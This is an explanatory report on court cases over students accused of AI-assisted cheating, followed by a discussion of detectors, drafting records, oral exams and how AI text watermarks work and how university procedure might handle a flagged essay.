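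Magistrate Judge Paul Levenson (2024), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, described how the teacher, Susan Petrie, followed this up by opening the document's revision history. She found that the students had pasted in large parts of the script. RNH had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while other students had spent seven to nine hours in theirs. The first footnote cited a basketball book that does not exist, and the third cited another, supposedly by "Jane Doe".

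The day after Petrie confronted him, RNH met Andrew Hoey, the district's head of social studies. According to Hoey, RNH admitted copying text generated by Grammarly, and later that day he described the prompt he had typed. As Hoey reported it, this admission made clear how RNH had used the tool, unlike the remark about Grammarly that Newby disputed.

Turnitin's flag started the inquiry, but the school's case did not depend on it. When the parents' lawyer complained that the school had refused to hand over the Turnitin results, Levenson called the point "tangential" because Petrie had plainly detected the copying and confronted RNH with it.

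The school gave RNH a Saturday detention and zeros for his notes and draft script. It let him start again alone on a new topic, and he scored 65 on the new project. His grade for the year was a C-plus. Petrie calculated that it would have been a B-minus if she had graded the original work on quality alone. His school's National Honor Society chapter rejected him in March 2024 but admitted him that October.

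RNH's parents sued in September 2024, asking the court to expunge his detention and raise his grade to a B before he applied to colleges. They argued that the school had not made its rules on AI clear. The student handbook did not mention AI, but it banned "unauthorized use of technology" during an assessment. RNH had attended a lesson on AI in his English class, but he testified that he thought the rules in that lesson applied only to English.

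Some slides from that lesson supported him, since they referred to the policy "for this class". But according to the acting superintendent's notes of a meeting in June 2024, RNH had told her that the lesson taught students to be honest about how they used AI. Levenson thought RNH had probably said this, and concluded that the school could reasonably find that any student in RNH's position would have known that this use of AI broke the rules.

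The constitutional claim was weak. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the US Supreme Court required public schools to follow at least a minimal procedure before a suspension of ten days. RNH's school had not suspended him, so Levenson doubted that the Constitution entitled RNH to any particular procedure. In any case, the school had promptly told him and his parents what it had found and let them respond. The parents' lawyer conceded that the school had broken no law or regulation on procedure. The remaining argument was that the school's conduct was so extreme that it "shocks the conscience", but Levenson found no misconduct.

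The judge refused the injunction on 20 November 2024. The parents had argued that the C-plus would damage their son's college applications, but LCW reported that the judge thought nobody could know whether one mark would affect an admission decision. He also worried that an injunction would encourage lawsuits over routine school discipline.

Levenson described his findings of fact as preliminary, so the school had not yet won the case. *Judge denies motion for preliminary injunction in AI case involving Hingham student* (Meyer, 2024) reported that the family's lawyer said the case would continue. No final outcome was known by early December 2026.

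### Yang v. University of Minnesota: the exam

Haishan Yang already had a doctorate in economics from Utah State University when he started another, in health economics, at the University of Minnesota, a public university. On 5 August 2024, in his third year, he took an eight-hour written exam that he had to pass to continue. He could use class materials, but the instructions banned "any sort of Artificial Intelligence tools, such as ChatGPT".

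The four professors who graded the exam suspected that ChatGPT had written part of it. They entered the exam questions into ChatGPT and compared its answers with Yang's. According to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), they found near-identical examples and phrasing, with exact matches in several places. One grader, Peter Huckfeldt, wrote that the similarities "seemed extremely unlikely to be coincidental", the student newspaper Minnesota Daily reported. The professors also noticed an acronym that was not in the preparatory reading, ideas the class had not covered, and a style unlike Yang's earlier writing.

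This evidence is easier to check than a detector's score because anyone can read the two answers side by side. But two good answers to the same question will share terms and examples even if they were written independently, and ChatGPT has learned from much of the same literature as a doctoral student. The graders could have tested for this by comparing ChatGPT's answers with those of other students who took the exam. Published accounts of the case do not mention such a comparison or give the length of the passages that matched exactly.

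Yang accused one grader, Hannah Neprash, of altering ChatGPT's answer before she showed it to the others. He said she removed a summary paragraph and a header, changed bold text to plain, and supplied a PDF instead of a link to the conversation. A court filing in February 2025 called such changes "trivial differences, even if intentionally made". The edits could have made ChatGPT's answer look more like Yang's, but they could not have produced matching sentences. The lack of a link is a better objection, because ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time, and a link would have shown exactly what Neprash asked.

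A detector also put the likelihood of AI use at 89% for the suspect section and below 30% for the other questions. Roxanne Krietzman, of the university's Student Advocate Services, told the hearing that the suspect question made up only 6.6% of the exam. Yang, who grew up speaking Southern Min, a Chinese language, argued that detectors are less reliable on the writing of non-native English speakers.

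His explanation does not fit the scores very well, because if his style of English had misled the software, his other answers should have scored high too. The scores look more like those of a student who used AI for one question, although a single false positive would produce the same pattern.

Yang had faced a similar accusation a year earlier over homework that, according to TechSpot, contained the words "make it more casual, like a foreign student write but no ai". This reads like an instruction to a chatbot. Yang said he had used AI only to check his English, and the university gave him a warning. The incident made the professors' suspicion more reasonable, but it was not evidence about what he did in the exam.

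### Yang's hearing

Yang sent the university's Office for Community Standards a 35-page denial. The office let him either accept expulsion or go to a formal hearing. He chose the hearing, which took place on 15 November 2024 before five faculty members and students.

An advocate from Student Advocate Services represented him. Both sides presented exhibits, gave opening and closing statements, and cross-examined witnesses (Brown, 2026, *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*).

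Yang's advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers during the hearing to challenge the graders' comparison. The chair, JaneAnne Murray, stopped this, saying the committee "does not create new evidence". A demonstration might have shown how much ChatGPT's answers vary, but Yang had known about the comparison for months and could have prepared his own answers in advance, giving the university's witnesses time to examine them.

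The panel voted 5–0 against Yang. According to Brown, it did not rely on the detector evidence. It accepted that the graders could recognize AI-written work, and it pointed to irrelevant sources and missing citations in the exam. It also thought Yang had made repeated excuses and given inconsistent testimony.

The panel's trust in the graders deserves some caution. Russell and colleagues found that people who do not use language models for writing are poor at recognizing AI text, and published accounts do not show how much experience the four graders had with such models. But the panel did not have to rely on the graders' judgment alone. It could read the two sets of answers, listen to Yang's advocate question the graders, and judge how consistent Yang's own account was.

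The panel expelled Yang because it thought he had destroyed the trust that doctoral students and their professors need. He appealed on 9 December, and Vice Provost Scott Lanyon upheld the expulsion on 7 January 2025. The expulsion also ended Yang's status as an international student, and with it his right to stay in the United States. He appears to be the first student the university has expelled over AI.

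### Yang's lawsuits

Yang responded with several lawsuits, which administrative law judge Megan McKenzie listed in *Order of Dismissal* (2025). On 26 December 2024 he sued Neprash for defamation in a Minnesota court, and on 8 January 2025 he sued several university employees in federal court. In March he asked the Minnesota Court of Appeals to review the expulsion and filed another suit accusing the university of breaking the state's data protection law.

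On 15 May 2025, McKenzie dismissed a separate complaint by Yang that the university had disclosed his private data, partly by entering his answers into ChatGPT and an AI detector. She found that the answers in his exhibits did not identify him and that he had cited no law preventing the university from using AI software to investigate cheating. She did not address whether the detector was accurate.

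In the federal case, Judge Jeffrey Bryan refused a preliminary injunction two days after Yang filed, according to PacerMonitor's *Yang v. University of Minnesota* (2025). The court dismissed the case on 31 October 2025.

Yang claimed that the expulsion was arbitrary, which required him to show that officials had acted in bad faith or departed substantially from accepted academic norms. The court found that they had made a reasoned decision based on evidence. He also claimed that the procedure was unfair. The court said that he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal, and that this claim was also premature because he had not exhausted his remedies under Minnesota law.

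LCW reported that the court dismissed the case without prejudice, which would let Yang file again. According to Mealey's *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (2025), the judge dismissed the claim of arbitrary treatment with prejudice, which would bar Yang from refiling it. Both reports could be right if the judge dismissed only the premature claim without prejudice.

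The Minnesota Court of Appeals ruled on Yang's appeal on 2 February 2026, five days after Justice Marber decided Newby's case. The decision is the closest comparison to Newby's because Yang also questioned whether the university had followed its own procedures and whether the evidence supported its finding.

Yang complained that the panel had interrupted him, limited his cross-examination and imposed time limits. He also said it had admitted unreliable evidence, including the detector score and an allegation the university had earlier dismissed. The court found that none of this broke the university's procedures. It rejected his complaint that he got the link to some of the ChatGPT evidence only at the end of the hearing, because he had known about the AI evidence for months. It also found that he had not shown that the people who decided his case were biased.

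The court listed the evidence the panel had relied on and found it substantial. The panel had not relied on the detector's score, so the court did not need to decide whether the detector was accurate. Leaving the score out made the expulsion easier to defend, although a panel that has seen a score of 89% may find it hard to ignore.

The federal ruling, which Steptoe presents as a "countervailing example" to Newby's, is easy to reconcile with it. Minnesota could show the judges a hearing, a unanimous vote and a list of reasons, whereas Adelphi had held no hearing for Newby and had nothing comparable to show.

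Some of Yang's other lawsuits were still open in February 2026, and no later result in them was known by early December.

### Rignol v. Yale: a dispute over a file

Thierry Rignol, a French investor living in Texas, paid Yale $208,500 in tuition for a part-time business degree. In spring 2024 he took a four-hour final exam that allowed books but not the internet or AI. A teaching assistant flagged only his exam out of 72, partly because it was unusually long, according to eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026).

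One of the professors also noted that GPTZero rated several answers as probably AI-written, that one answer overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's answer to the same question, and that Rignol had done relatively badly on the question where AI tools were least helpful. The teaching team doubted that anyone could write so much polished text in four hours, but did not test this. Rignol replied that the work was his own and that GPTZero was biased against non-native speakers.

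The poor answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because a question that is hard for ChatGPT may also be hard for students. The overlap could be stronger evidence, depending on how long it is and how closely other students' answers matched ChatGPT's.

In August 2024 Yale repeatedly asked Rignol for the Microsoft Word file behind the PDF he had submitted. He did not send one, and at his hearing on 8 November he said he had written the exam in Apple Pages. He sent the Pages file about an hour after the hearing. The committee also wanted to examine his laptop, and he asked to bring it the following week.

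That evening the committee found that he had not been forthcoming, which Yale treats as a separate violation, and it suspended him for a year. Later in November it found that he had broken the exam rules and gave him an F.

The suspension therefore rested on how Rignol behaved during the investigation, so Yale could defend it even if he proved that GPTZero was useless. A judge asked at a hearing why a reasonable person trying to cooperate would not have said that he had used Pages. Yale could also have asked for the original file in whatever format he had. Published accounts do not describe what the Pages file showed about how he wrote the exam.

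Rignol sued Yale on 3 February 2025 under the name John Doe, alleging that it had discriminated against him as a French native, according to Government Technology's *Yale Student Suing Over Accusation of Improper AI Use*. Because Yale is private, he also claimed breach of contract. He has since added a claim that Yale wanted to silence his conservative political views.

Judge Sarah Russell refused to let Rignol sue Yale anonymously. Poets & Quants' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student's AI-Linked Suspension* quotes her as taking his fear of humiliation seriously but finding it insufficient to justify anonymity. In May 2025 she also denied him a preliminary injunction. In the extracts in Libertarian Guide's *No Preliminary Injunction for Yale MBA Student Suing Over Discipline*, she recounts Yale's conclusion that Rignol had used AI, but a refusal of temporary relief does not settle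 whether he did.

Yale then asked the judge to dismiss the case. Rignol objected that Yale wanted her to accept its version of events, when a judge at that stage must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true (Law360, *Suspended Yale Student Defends Suit Over Cheating Claims*, 2025). The judge paused discovery, the stage at which the parties must hand over evidence, while she considered Yale's request (Steele, *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit*, 2025). Rignol's lawyers might have used discovery to obtain detailed evidence about how Yale used GPTZero.

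By August 2026 the case had 125 docket entries and a third amended complaint with 13 claims, and no trial was expected soon. As of early December, there was no known ruling ending the case. Newby, by contrast, won a final ruling about six months after he sued.

### Doe v. Regents of the University of Michigan: disability and writing style

An undergraduate has sued the University of Michigan, a public university, alleging that it mistook traits linked to her disabilities for signs of AI. According to Government Technology's *Student Sues University of Michigan Over AI Misconduct Accusation*, she argues in her complaint that her generalized anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder explain the formal tone, meticulous structure and consistent style of her writing.

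Theo Nash, a graduate student who taught her in an introductory course, Great Books 191, accused her three times in autumn 2025. GradPilot found no commercial detector named in the case. According to the complaint, Nash relied on his own judgment of her style and on comparisons with AI output. She alleges that he gave an AI tool her outline and her instructors' feedback, then treated the output's resemblance to her essays as proof, which she calls a "circular methodology".

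If that is what Nash did, the student's criticism is sound. An essay written from her outline will make her points in her order, whether a person or an AI writes it. The Minnesota graders gave ChatGPT only the exam questions, so any resemblance to Yang's answers could not have come from his own text. The student's university has not commented on her lawsuit, and no court has yet decided whether her description of what Nash did is accurate.

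On 10 December 2025 the university found she had committed misconduct. It put her on disciplinary probation and told her to write a 1,000-word reflective essay. She appealed and filed a civil rights complaint, and the university paused the appeal while it reviewed the complaint. She says the penalties stayed in force during the pause, and that Nash was to grade the essays she could resubmit. Justice Marber criticized Adelphi for a similar overlap of roles, but under New York law and Adelphi's own rules.

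The student sued as Jane Doe on 9 February 2026 under two federal laws against disability discrimination and the constitutional guarantee of due process. Her case could let a court decide whether a student's disabilities can explain a style that looks like AI writing, a question Justice Marber left open. Doe would need evidence that readers mistake the writing of people with her disorders for AI, but the studies of detectors and human readers discussed earlier did not test writers with either disorder.

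According to GradPilot, the court refused her a preliminary injunction in May 2026 and was considering the university's request to dismiss the case. On 28 July Judge Laurie Michelson ruled that she could not sue under a pseudonym. Doe had argued that the accusation would harm her reputation and her chances of practicing as a physician. Judge Michelson called the claim of stigma "unsupported" and found nothing exceptional in a lawsuit that revealed a student's mental health conditions. Law professor Eugene Volokh published extracts from the ruling in Reason magazine.

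The ruling follows the usual practice in American courts, but it makes such lawsuits less attractive because a student on probation may damage her reputation more by suing over the penalty than by accepting it. No later ruling in the case was known by early December 2026.

### Kato v. Palo Alto Unified School District: a suit the family dropped

Takashi Kato sued his son's public school district in California in May 2026. His son, a student at Palo Alto High School, had written an essay on Arthur Miller's play *The Crucible* the previous autumn. Turnitin flagged 76% of it, and the teacher, Sarah Bartlett, made him write another in class. The Almanac, a local newspaper, reported that he got a D on the new essay, which lowered his grade for the course. Bartlett said the student had admitted using Grammarly to find synonyms, which Kato denied.

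The family gave the school nearly 1,200 pages of drafts and notes, along with access to the document's revision history. Kato alleged that the school had treated Turnitin's result as "dispositive" without giving his son a real chance to respond. He also alleged that the school had discriminated against his son as a multilingual Asian boy and retaliated after the family complained.

Newby had offered to rewrite his essay, while Kato asked the court to stop in-class rewrites. The cases differ partly because Bartlett used the second essay to set the student's grade. A student who spent two weeks revising an essay at home may well do worse in a classroom, so the D on the second essay did not show that AI had written the first.

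Cartwright reported in *Family drops lawsuit that disputed PAUSD's claims their son cheated* that the family dropped the lawsuit on 2 September 2026 and that the son moved to another school. Their lawyer, Evan Nelson, blamed further retaliation by the district. Cartwright gave the final grade as a B, but The Almanac had reported a C. The case ended before any judge had ruled on the accusation.

### Do students win only on procedure?

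| Case | Court | Legal standard or claim | Evidence of AI use | Procedure | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newby | New York trial court | Rational basis and the university's own rules | Turnitin score of 100%, professor's reading, disputed remark about Grammarly | Meeting, written reply, appeal by email | Student won; record expunged |
| Harris | Federal, Massachusetts | Due process, at the injunction stage | Turnitin flag, revision history, invented books, admission | Meetings with teacher and department head | Injunction refused; final outcome unknown |
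| Yang | Federal, Minnesota | Due process | Comparison with ChatGPT, graders' judgment, detector score the panel did not rely on | Full hearing with advocate and cross-examination; internal appeal | Dismissed |
| Yang | Minnesota Court of Appeals | Substantial evidence, the university's procedures, due process | Same | Same | Expulsion upheld |
| Rignol | Federal, Connecticut | Contract, discrimination and other claims | GPTZero, overlap with ChatGPT, length of exam | Committee hearing | Injunction refused; no final ruling known |
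| Doe | Federal, Michigan | Disability discrimination, due process | Instructor's judgment, comparison with AI output | Internal finding; appeal paused | Injunction and pseudonym refused; no final ruling known |
| Kato | Federal, California | Discrimination, retaliation, due process | Turnitin score of 76%, disputed remark about Grammarly | Exchanges with the school; rewrite in class | Family dropped the suit |

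GradPilot concludes from these cases that no court has ruled AI detectors invalid, which matches the rulings described here. It also concludes that "students who win, win on due process", but that pattern is based on one student. Courts have reached final decisions about the discipline of only two of the six students, Newby and Yang, and only Newby won.

Newby's victory does not fully fit the description either, because Justice Marber's first reason, the professor's email, concerned the evidence rather than the procedure. GradPilot also lists a refused disability accommodation among the grounds on which students win, but no student in its table has won that way.

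The legal standard probably mattered as much as the procedure. Newby received a meeting, a chance to respond in writing and a penalty well short of suspension, much like what RNH received in Hingham. He might well have lost under the constitutional test that Levenson applied. He won in New York partly because Adelphi had promised its students more than that test requires and a state judge could enforce that promise.

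The courts have not ruled on detector accuracy because they have not needed to. Every school that defended its finding before a judge had evidence besides a detector score, such as RNH's citations of invented books or the resemblance between Yang's answers and ChatGPT's. Under the standards these courts apply, a school does not have to prove that its software is accurate if its other evidence is good enough.

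Lawsuits are also a poor sample of accusations. A student with convincing proof may be cleared without going to court. GradPilot gives the example of William Quarterman, a student at the University of California, Davis, who cleared himself in 2023 with his document's edit history after GPTZero flagged his work. Schools probably drop many of the accusations in which the detector was most clearly wrong, so those cases seldom reach a court.

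A judge would have to consider accuracy more directly if a school punished a student based only on a detector's score and the student presented evidence of how often the detector was wrong about similar writing. Kato's case came closest, by his account, although Bartlett also relied on the supposed remark about Grammarly.

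## How universities now check who wrote a paper

Since 2023 some universities have turned off Turnitin's AI detector, while others have kept it and told professors not to rely on its score alone. Either way, a professor who suspects that AI wrote a paper needs other evidence, such as drafts, an interview or writing done under supervision.

### Universities that turned the detector off

Vanderbilt University told faculty in *Turnitin's New AI Writing Detection (and what it means for your teaching)* (2023) that they could use the detector from 4 April 2023. It disabled the tool that August after testing it for several months and talking to Turnitin and other universities, according to its *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023).

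Vanderbilt submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would mislabel 750 papers a year, according to DailyAI's *US colleges discourage use of Turnitin's AI detection feature*. OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022, so people wrote nearly all of those papers, and it is fair to apply the 1% rate to the full total. At the lower error rate Turnitin later measured, the detector would mislabel about 380. A flag becomes an accusation only when a professor acts on it, and Vanderbilt's figure does not show how often that would happen.

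Vanderbilt also objected to sending students' work to an outside company with unclear privacy policies, and complained that Turnitin had not explained how the detector worked. Turnitin has since published an outline of its method.

Other universities gave similar reasons. Baylor University's *Turnitin AI Expiration* announced that the university would let its access to the detector lapse at the end of December 2023, mainly because of doubts about accuracy. Colorado State University's *Why you can't find Turnitin's AI Writing Detection tool* objected that professors could not compare a suspect passage with a source, as they can when Turnitin finds copied text, and could not switch the score off for their own classes.

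The University of Waterloo, in Canada, used Turnitin's AI detector until September 2025. Its *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites research that detectors are unreliable and biased against students whose first language is not English. The three studies it cites on reliability date from 2023 and 2024. The more favorable tests of other detectors came later, but they did not cover Turnitin's.

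Texas A&M University's *Challenges with AI Detection Tools* warns that detectors struggle to keep up as AI writing improves. The 2026 study of scientific abstracts supports that concern.

### Universities that kept it

Professors who assign essays as homework may have thousands of submissions to check, and educators told Newsday that this is difficult without automated tools. Universities that keep using AI detection software therefore tend to focus on what a professor does after the software flags a paper.

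Southern University offers Turnitin's detector through Canvas, its course website software. Its guidance, *Accessing and Interpreting AI Writing Detection in Canvas (Turnitin)*, sets rules for what it calls "academically defensible use". *Using Turnitin's AI Detection with Care* tells instructors to expect false positives, especially for multilingual students and those who write formally. It advises them to start by asking how the student worked, without assuming misconduct, and to involve the department chair if they are still unsure. Adelphi's current rules are similar.

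Professors can still suspect students after a university turns off its AI detection software, and readers without experience of AI writing often misjudge whether a person or an AI wrote a paper. A good detector could protect some students from a professor's mistaken hunch, if the professor takes a low score as seriously as a high one.

Montclair State University in New Jersey advises its faculty against using AI detectors. Emily Isaacs, its interim associate provost, told Newsday that the detectors are right most of the time "but you can't count on them". She added that there is "no smoking gun" because AI produces new text.

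### How many false accusations are acceptable?

James Brusseau, a philosopher at Pace University, thinks the disagreement is mainly about how many false flags a university will tolerate. He asked Newsday whether the limit should be one in a million, one in 1,000 or one in 100. If people had written all 75,000 of Vanderbilt's papers in a year, those rates would produce one false flag every 13 years, 75 a year or 750 a year.

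Brusseau's answer depends partly on the penalty. A false flag does little harm if the student only has to redo the work under supervision. If the consequences are worse, or the student gets no second attempt, he thinks "the cost of using these tools might be too high".

The immediate penalty can be a poor measure of the harm. Newby's family, for example, worried more about a second accusation than about the workshop. A university could reasonably ask for a supervised rewrite on fairly weak evidence if the rewrite left no record, and require much stronger evidence before recording a violation.

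Jim Samuel, who researches AI at Rutgers University, is more worried about doing nothing. He told Newsday that avoiding false accusations is essential and that certainty about AI use is rarely possible. But he thinks it would be "very counterproductive" if students concluded that they could use AI and earn top grades without consequences. Students who do their own work would then compete against those who don't, and those who rely on AI would learn less.

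Universities can easily underestimate the harm of undetected AI use because nobody complains about it, while a false accusation can lead to an appeal or a lawsuit. In a survey that the American Association of Colleges and Universities and Elon University published in January 2026, 73% of professors had dealt with academic integrity problems involving AI.

Universities cannot decide from data alone how to weigh the two errors against each other, and students have a stake in the decision. The University of Virginia is forming an elected student council to advise professors and administrators on technology, including questions about cheating.

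A university can reduce both wrongful findings and missed cases if professors use a detector only to decide which papers to look into, and then gather better evidence. Adjusting the detector's threshold can't reduce both. With this approach, the university can tolerate more false flags because most of them will never become findings.

### Drafts and writing records

Word processors such as Google Docs can store earlier versions of a file, which show when text appeared and whether the writer typed it or pasted it in. These version histories counted against the student in Hingham and cleared William Quarterman in California.

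The file's history shows how words got into the file but not where they came from. A student can read a chatbot's answer on a phone and type it out, or use a program that types it at a human pace. An honest student can also leave a suspicious record by drafting by hand, working through each sentence with a tutor and then typing up the polished essay in one sitting. If Newby worked with notebooks and tutors, as his mother described, his notes might have helped him more than the file's history.

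Drafts are better evidence of who wrote a paper when they differ from one another. A weak argument that the student later drops, or a clumsy sentence that improves over three versions, is tedious to fake, although a chatbot can produce a rough draft on request. Notes that a professor or tutor saw before the deadline are stronger evidence, because the student could not have invented them after the accusation.

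Some companies sell software that keeps a fuller record. Grammarly's Authorship tracks which parts of a document the student typed, pasted or generated with AI. Turnitin's Clarity gives students an online space to write in and lets the teacher review how the text developed. Both work only if the student uses them from the start, so neither could have helped once Oelze became suspicious of a finished essay. As with version history, a student can also get around them by typing out text from another screen.

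These tools collect much more about a student than a detector, which needs only the finished paper. A writing record may include abandoned ideas, working hours and long pauses. The privacy concern that Vanderbilt raised about detectors therefore applies even more to these tools, and a university that requires one should limit who can see the record and how long it is kept.

Disabled students may also produce unusual writing records. Dictation software can insert whole sentences at once, and a student with an attention disorder may write nothing for days and then a great deal in one night. A professor who knows only what typical records look like could mistake either for pasting. A university that treats a missing record as suspicious puts pressure on students whose assistive software does not work with its chosen tool.

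### Interviews, handwriting and oral exams

An interview about the paper tests whether the student understands it. A professor can ask what a phrase means, why the student chose a source, or what a particular example adds to a paragraph. If the student cannot explain the argument at all, that is strong evidence that someone or something else wrote the paper. A good answer is weaker evidence that the student wrote it, because a student can study an essay that AI wrote.

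Nerves, a poor memory or a language disorder can also make a real author sound unprepared. Newby's auditory processing disorder, for example, could make spoken questions hard to follow. Sending the questions in writing beforehand would make an interview fairer for him, though it would give a dishonest student time to prepare. A professor can reduce that problem by sending the main topics in advance and showing any follow-up questions on paper at the meeting.

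When students write under supervision, the professor knows who is writing and doesn't need to investigate. The law firm Steptoe suggests replacing some take-home papers with exams in blue books (the paper booklets American colleges use), oral exams, or assignments with several drafts. As early as June 2023, a taskforce at Royal Roads University in Canada told faculty to examine and perhaps revise how they assess students, according to Veletsianos, who led it.

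Handwritten exams reliably show what a student can write alone in an hour or two, but they do not test whether the student can research a topic for several weeks or improve a draft. Students whose main strength is patience, as Newby's seems to be, will do worse on them. These exams are also a poor way to check an earlier paper if the professor expects the same quality, as the dispute in Palo Alto showed. Students who have trouble with handwriting may need a computer without internet access, extra time or someone to write for them, all of which require staff and rooms.

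Oral exams are harder to cheat in and let the examiner follow up on a weak answer, but they take a lot of time. At 20 minutes per student, a class of 30 takes ten hours, and a professor with four such classes would need a full working week. Britt Paris of the American Association of University Professors told Newsday that many adjuncts, who teach one course at a time on short contracts, earn roughly $2,000 per class. She said their workloads had already grown dramatically as they redesigned courses and spent longer on grading to account for AI.

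Brusseau suggested that AI could do some of this work through oral exams in which a program assesses a student's spoken answers in real time and prompts the student for more when needed. He thinks this makes it almost impossible to use AI to generate the answers. That seems right if someone is watching the student, but at home a second device could pick up the questions and display replies. The program would also have to handle speech disorders and strong accents, and the university would have to decide what to do with the voice recordings.

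### How a text watermark works

A watermark lets a company recognize text from its own models. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains how the company watermarks Claude's text using a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text.

A language model often has several suitable choices for the next word, such as "overcast" or "grey" in a sentence about the weather. Normally the system picks one at random. With a watermark, it instead calculates the choice from a secret key and the few words before it. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the words match it more often than expected by chance.

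Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) illustrates this with a 55-word paragraph that has eight places where a similar word would have worked. Seven of the eight words match the key in the watermarked version, compared with four in the ordinary version, which is the number expected if each word had a 50% chance of matching.

Eight words are too few to support an accusation, because ordinary text would match the key on at least seven of them about 3.5% of the time. But in an 80-word essay, the chance of ordinary text matching on at least 70 words is far below one in a billion.

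A student's style should not affect the chance that their paper accidentally matches a watermark's secret key, even if they write formally, repeat phrases or work with a tutor. Turnitin's detector does look at style, so a watermark would avoid the main worry about testing an autistic or heavily tutored student with such software.

### Which companies use watermarks

Of the three main American developers, Google has watermarked text the longest. It announced in May 2024 that it was adding its watermark to text from the Gemini app and website (Google DeepMind, 2024). In November 2025, *Indicator Watermarking* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) found no text watermark at Anthropic. OpenAI had developed one but was still looking for alternatives, partly because it feared that a watermark would stigmatize non-native English speakers. So when Newby submitted his essay in 2024, a watermark check could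 have revealed only the use of Gemini.

This changed in 2026 because of the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to make AI-generated text identifiable by machine. PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID* reports that the accompanying code of practice calls for watermarks on free-form text of more than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The Act's requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reports that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft agreed to the rules.

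The companies apply watermarks differently. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that now watermark text worldwide. OpenAI announced its plans on 5 October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's text would carry a watermark only in the EU, while businesses that build on OpenAI's models could switch it on anywhere. An essay that ChatGPT writes for a student in New York therefore has no watermark by default.

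Most professors could not check a paper for a watermark. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) explains that AI companies tightly control their keys and detectors. Anthropic accepts applications from educational organizations, but its detector is still in private preview. OpenAI limits its detector to approved researchers and expert organizations, citing the risk of errors. Google's public checks cover images, video and audio, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. EU rules on making the detectors work together take effect in February 2027 and may reduce the number of separate checks a university would need.

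### Why a missing watermark does not prove human authorship

Anthropic's detector recognizes only Claude's watermark, because each company has its own key. A paper in which it finds no watermark could still have come from ChatGPT, an older version of Claude, or a model run on someone's own computer. The watermark is also weaker in short passages and in factual ones, where the model has little choice of words.

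Editing makes a watermark much harder to detect. With its detector set to flag about 1% of unmarked text by mistake, OpenAI found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, Rijo reported. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%. A student who rewrites an AI essay in his own words may remove the watermark without meaning to.

Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, 40 of them with a model that leaves a watermark the university's detector looks for. If the detector finds 80% of those 40 and wrongly flags 1% of the 900 human essays, it will flag 32 AI essays and 9 human ones. AI wrote 68 of the 959 essays it does not flag, so a clean result lowers the chance that AI wrote an essay from 10% to only about 7%. In *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, Ziv (2026) worries that people will trust such results too much and accept unmarked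 content as genuine.

Finding a watermark does not prove cheating either, even if the detector is right. Anthropic says its watermark cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. Correcting punctuation usually changes too few words to leave a detectable signal, but a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word. The detector would give the same result for an essay that a student wrote in Spanish and had Claude translate as for one that Claude wrote at a student's request.

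In *Watermarks are not the solution*, Earp and his colleagues (2026) argue that in academic publishing, even perfect detection of AI-generated text would be a poor measure of how much a person contributed intellectually. For a student essay, it matters what the professor was testing. Using AI to translate an essay defeats the purpose of a course that grades English prose, but it may matter much less in one that grades historical argument.

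### How a university could handle an essay like Newby's

Suppose a student with the same diagnosis and tutors submits the same essay today. Turnitin's AI detector scores it 100%, and the professor does not recognize the student's voice. Steptoe advises universities to treat a flag as a lead to follow up with the student, so the professor leaves the grade open and does not file a report yet.

He writes to the student, identifies the passages that concern him, and invites him to bring an adviser and any notes to a meeting. There he asks where the student found the phrase "apostolic journeys", why he used works that were not on the reading list, and what his tutors changed. He also asks whether the student used Grammarly and, if so, for what. Before leaving, they agree on a written record of the answers. Such a record might have prevented the dispute over what Newby had told Oelze about Grammarly.

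The student then supplies his notebooks, drafts and the document's history. The professor asks the tutor for a short statement about when the tutor and student met, which drafts the tutor saw, and who suggested the more advanced vocabulary. The professor should also ask whether the tutor used AI to reword anything, since the student might not know. The tutor has some reason to defend their work together, so dated notes or drafts would make the statement more convincing.

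This evidence could greatly raise or lower the probability of AI use. Under the assumptions used earlier, one flag from Turnitin and two contrary results left that probability at about 49%. If the notes and the tutor's account are five times as likely when the student wrote the essay as when AI did, it falls to about 16%. It rises to about 79% if there are no notes, the tutor remembers a different paper, and the student cannot explain his sources, assuming that combination is four times as likely when AI wrote the essay as when the student did. These multiples are invented, and in a real case the decision-maker would have to judge how strong the evidence is.

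In the first case, the professor drops the matter and grades the essay, perhaps harshly, because it strays from the assignment. In the second, he reports it. If the evidence is balanced, the university should not record a violation, because it has not shown that a violation is more likely than not. The professor could still ask the student to write a supervised essay on a related topic, with their usual accommodations, and grade that instead.

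If the professor does file a report, someone else should decide the case. The written decision should specify whether the student is accused of using AI to write the essay or to polish their own text, and explain why the evidence against the student outweighs the drafts, the tutor's statement and any contrary detector scores. A page would be enough for a case this small.

An appeal should then go to someone who had no part in the case and can consider whether the first decision-maker weighed the evidence sensibly, as well as whether the university followed its procedure. That person needs the whole file, including the student's reply, and should answer the student's main arguments in writing. Even if this took ten hours of staff time, it would cost far less than the lawsuit over Newby's essay.
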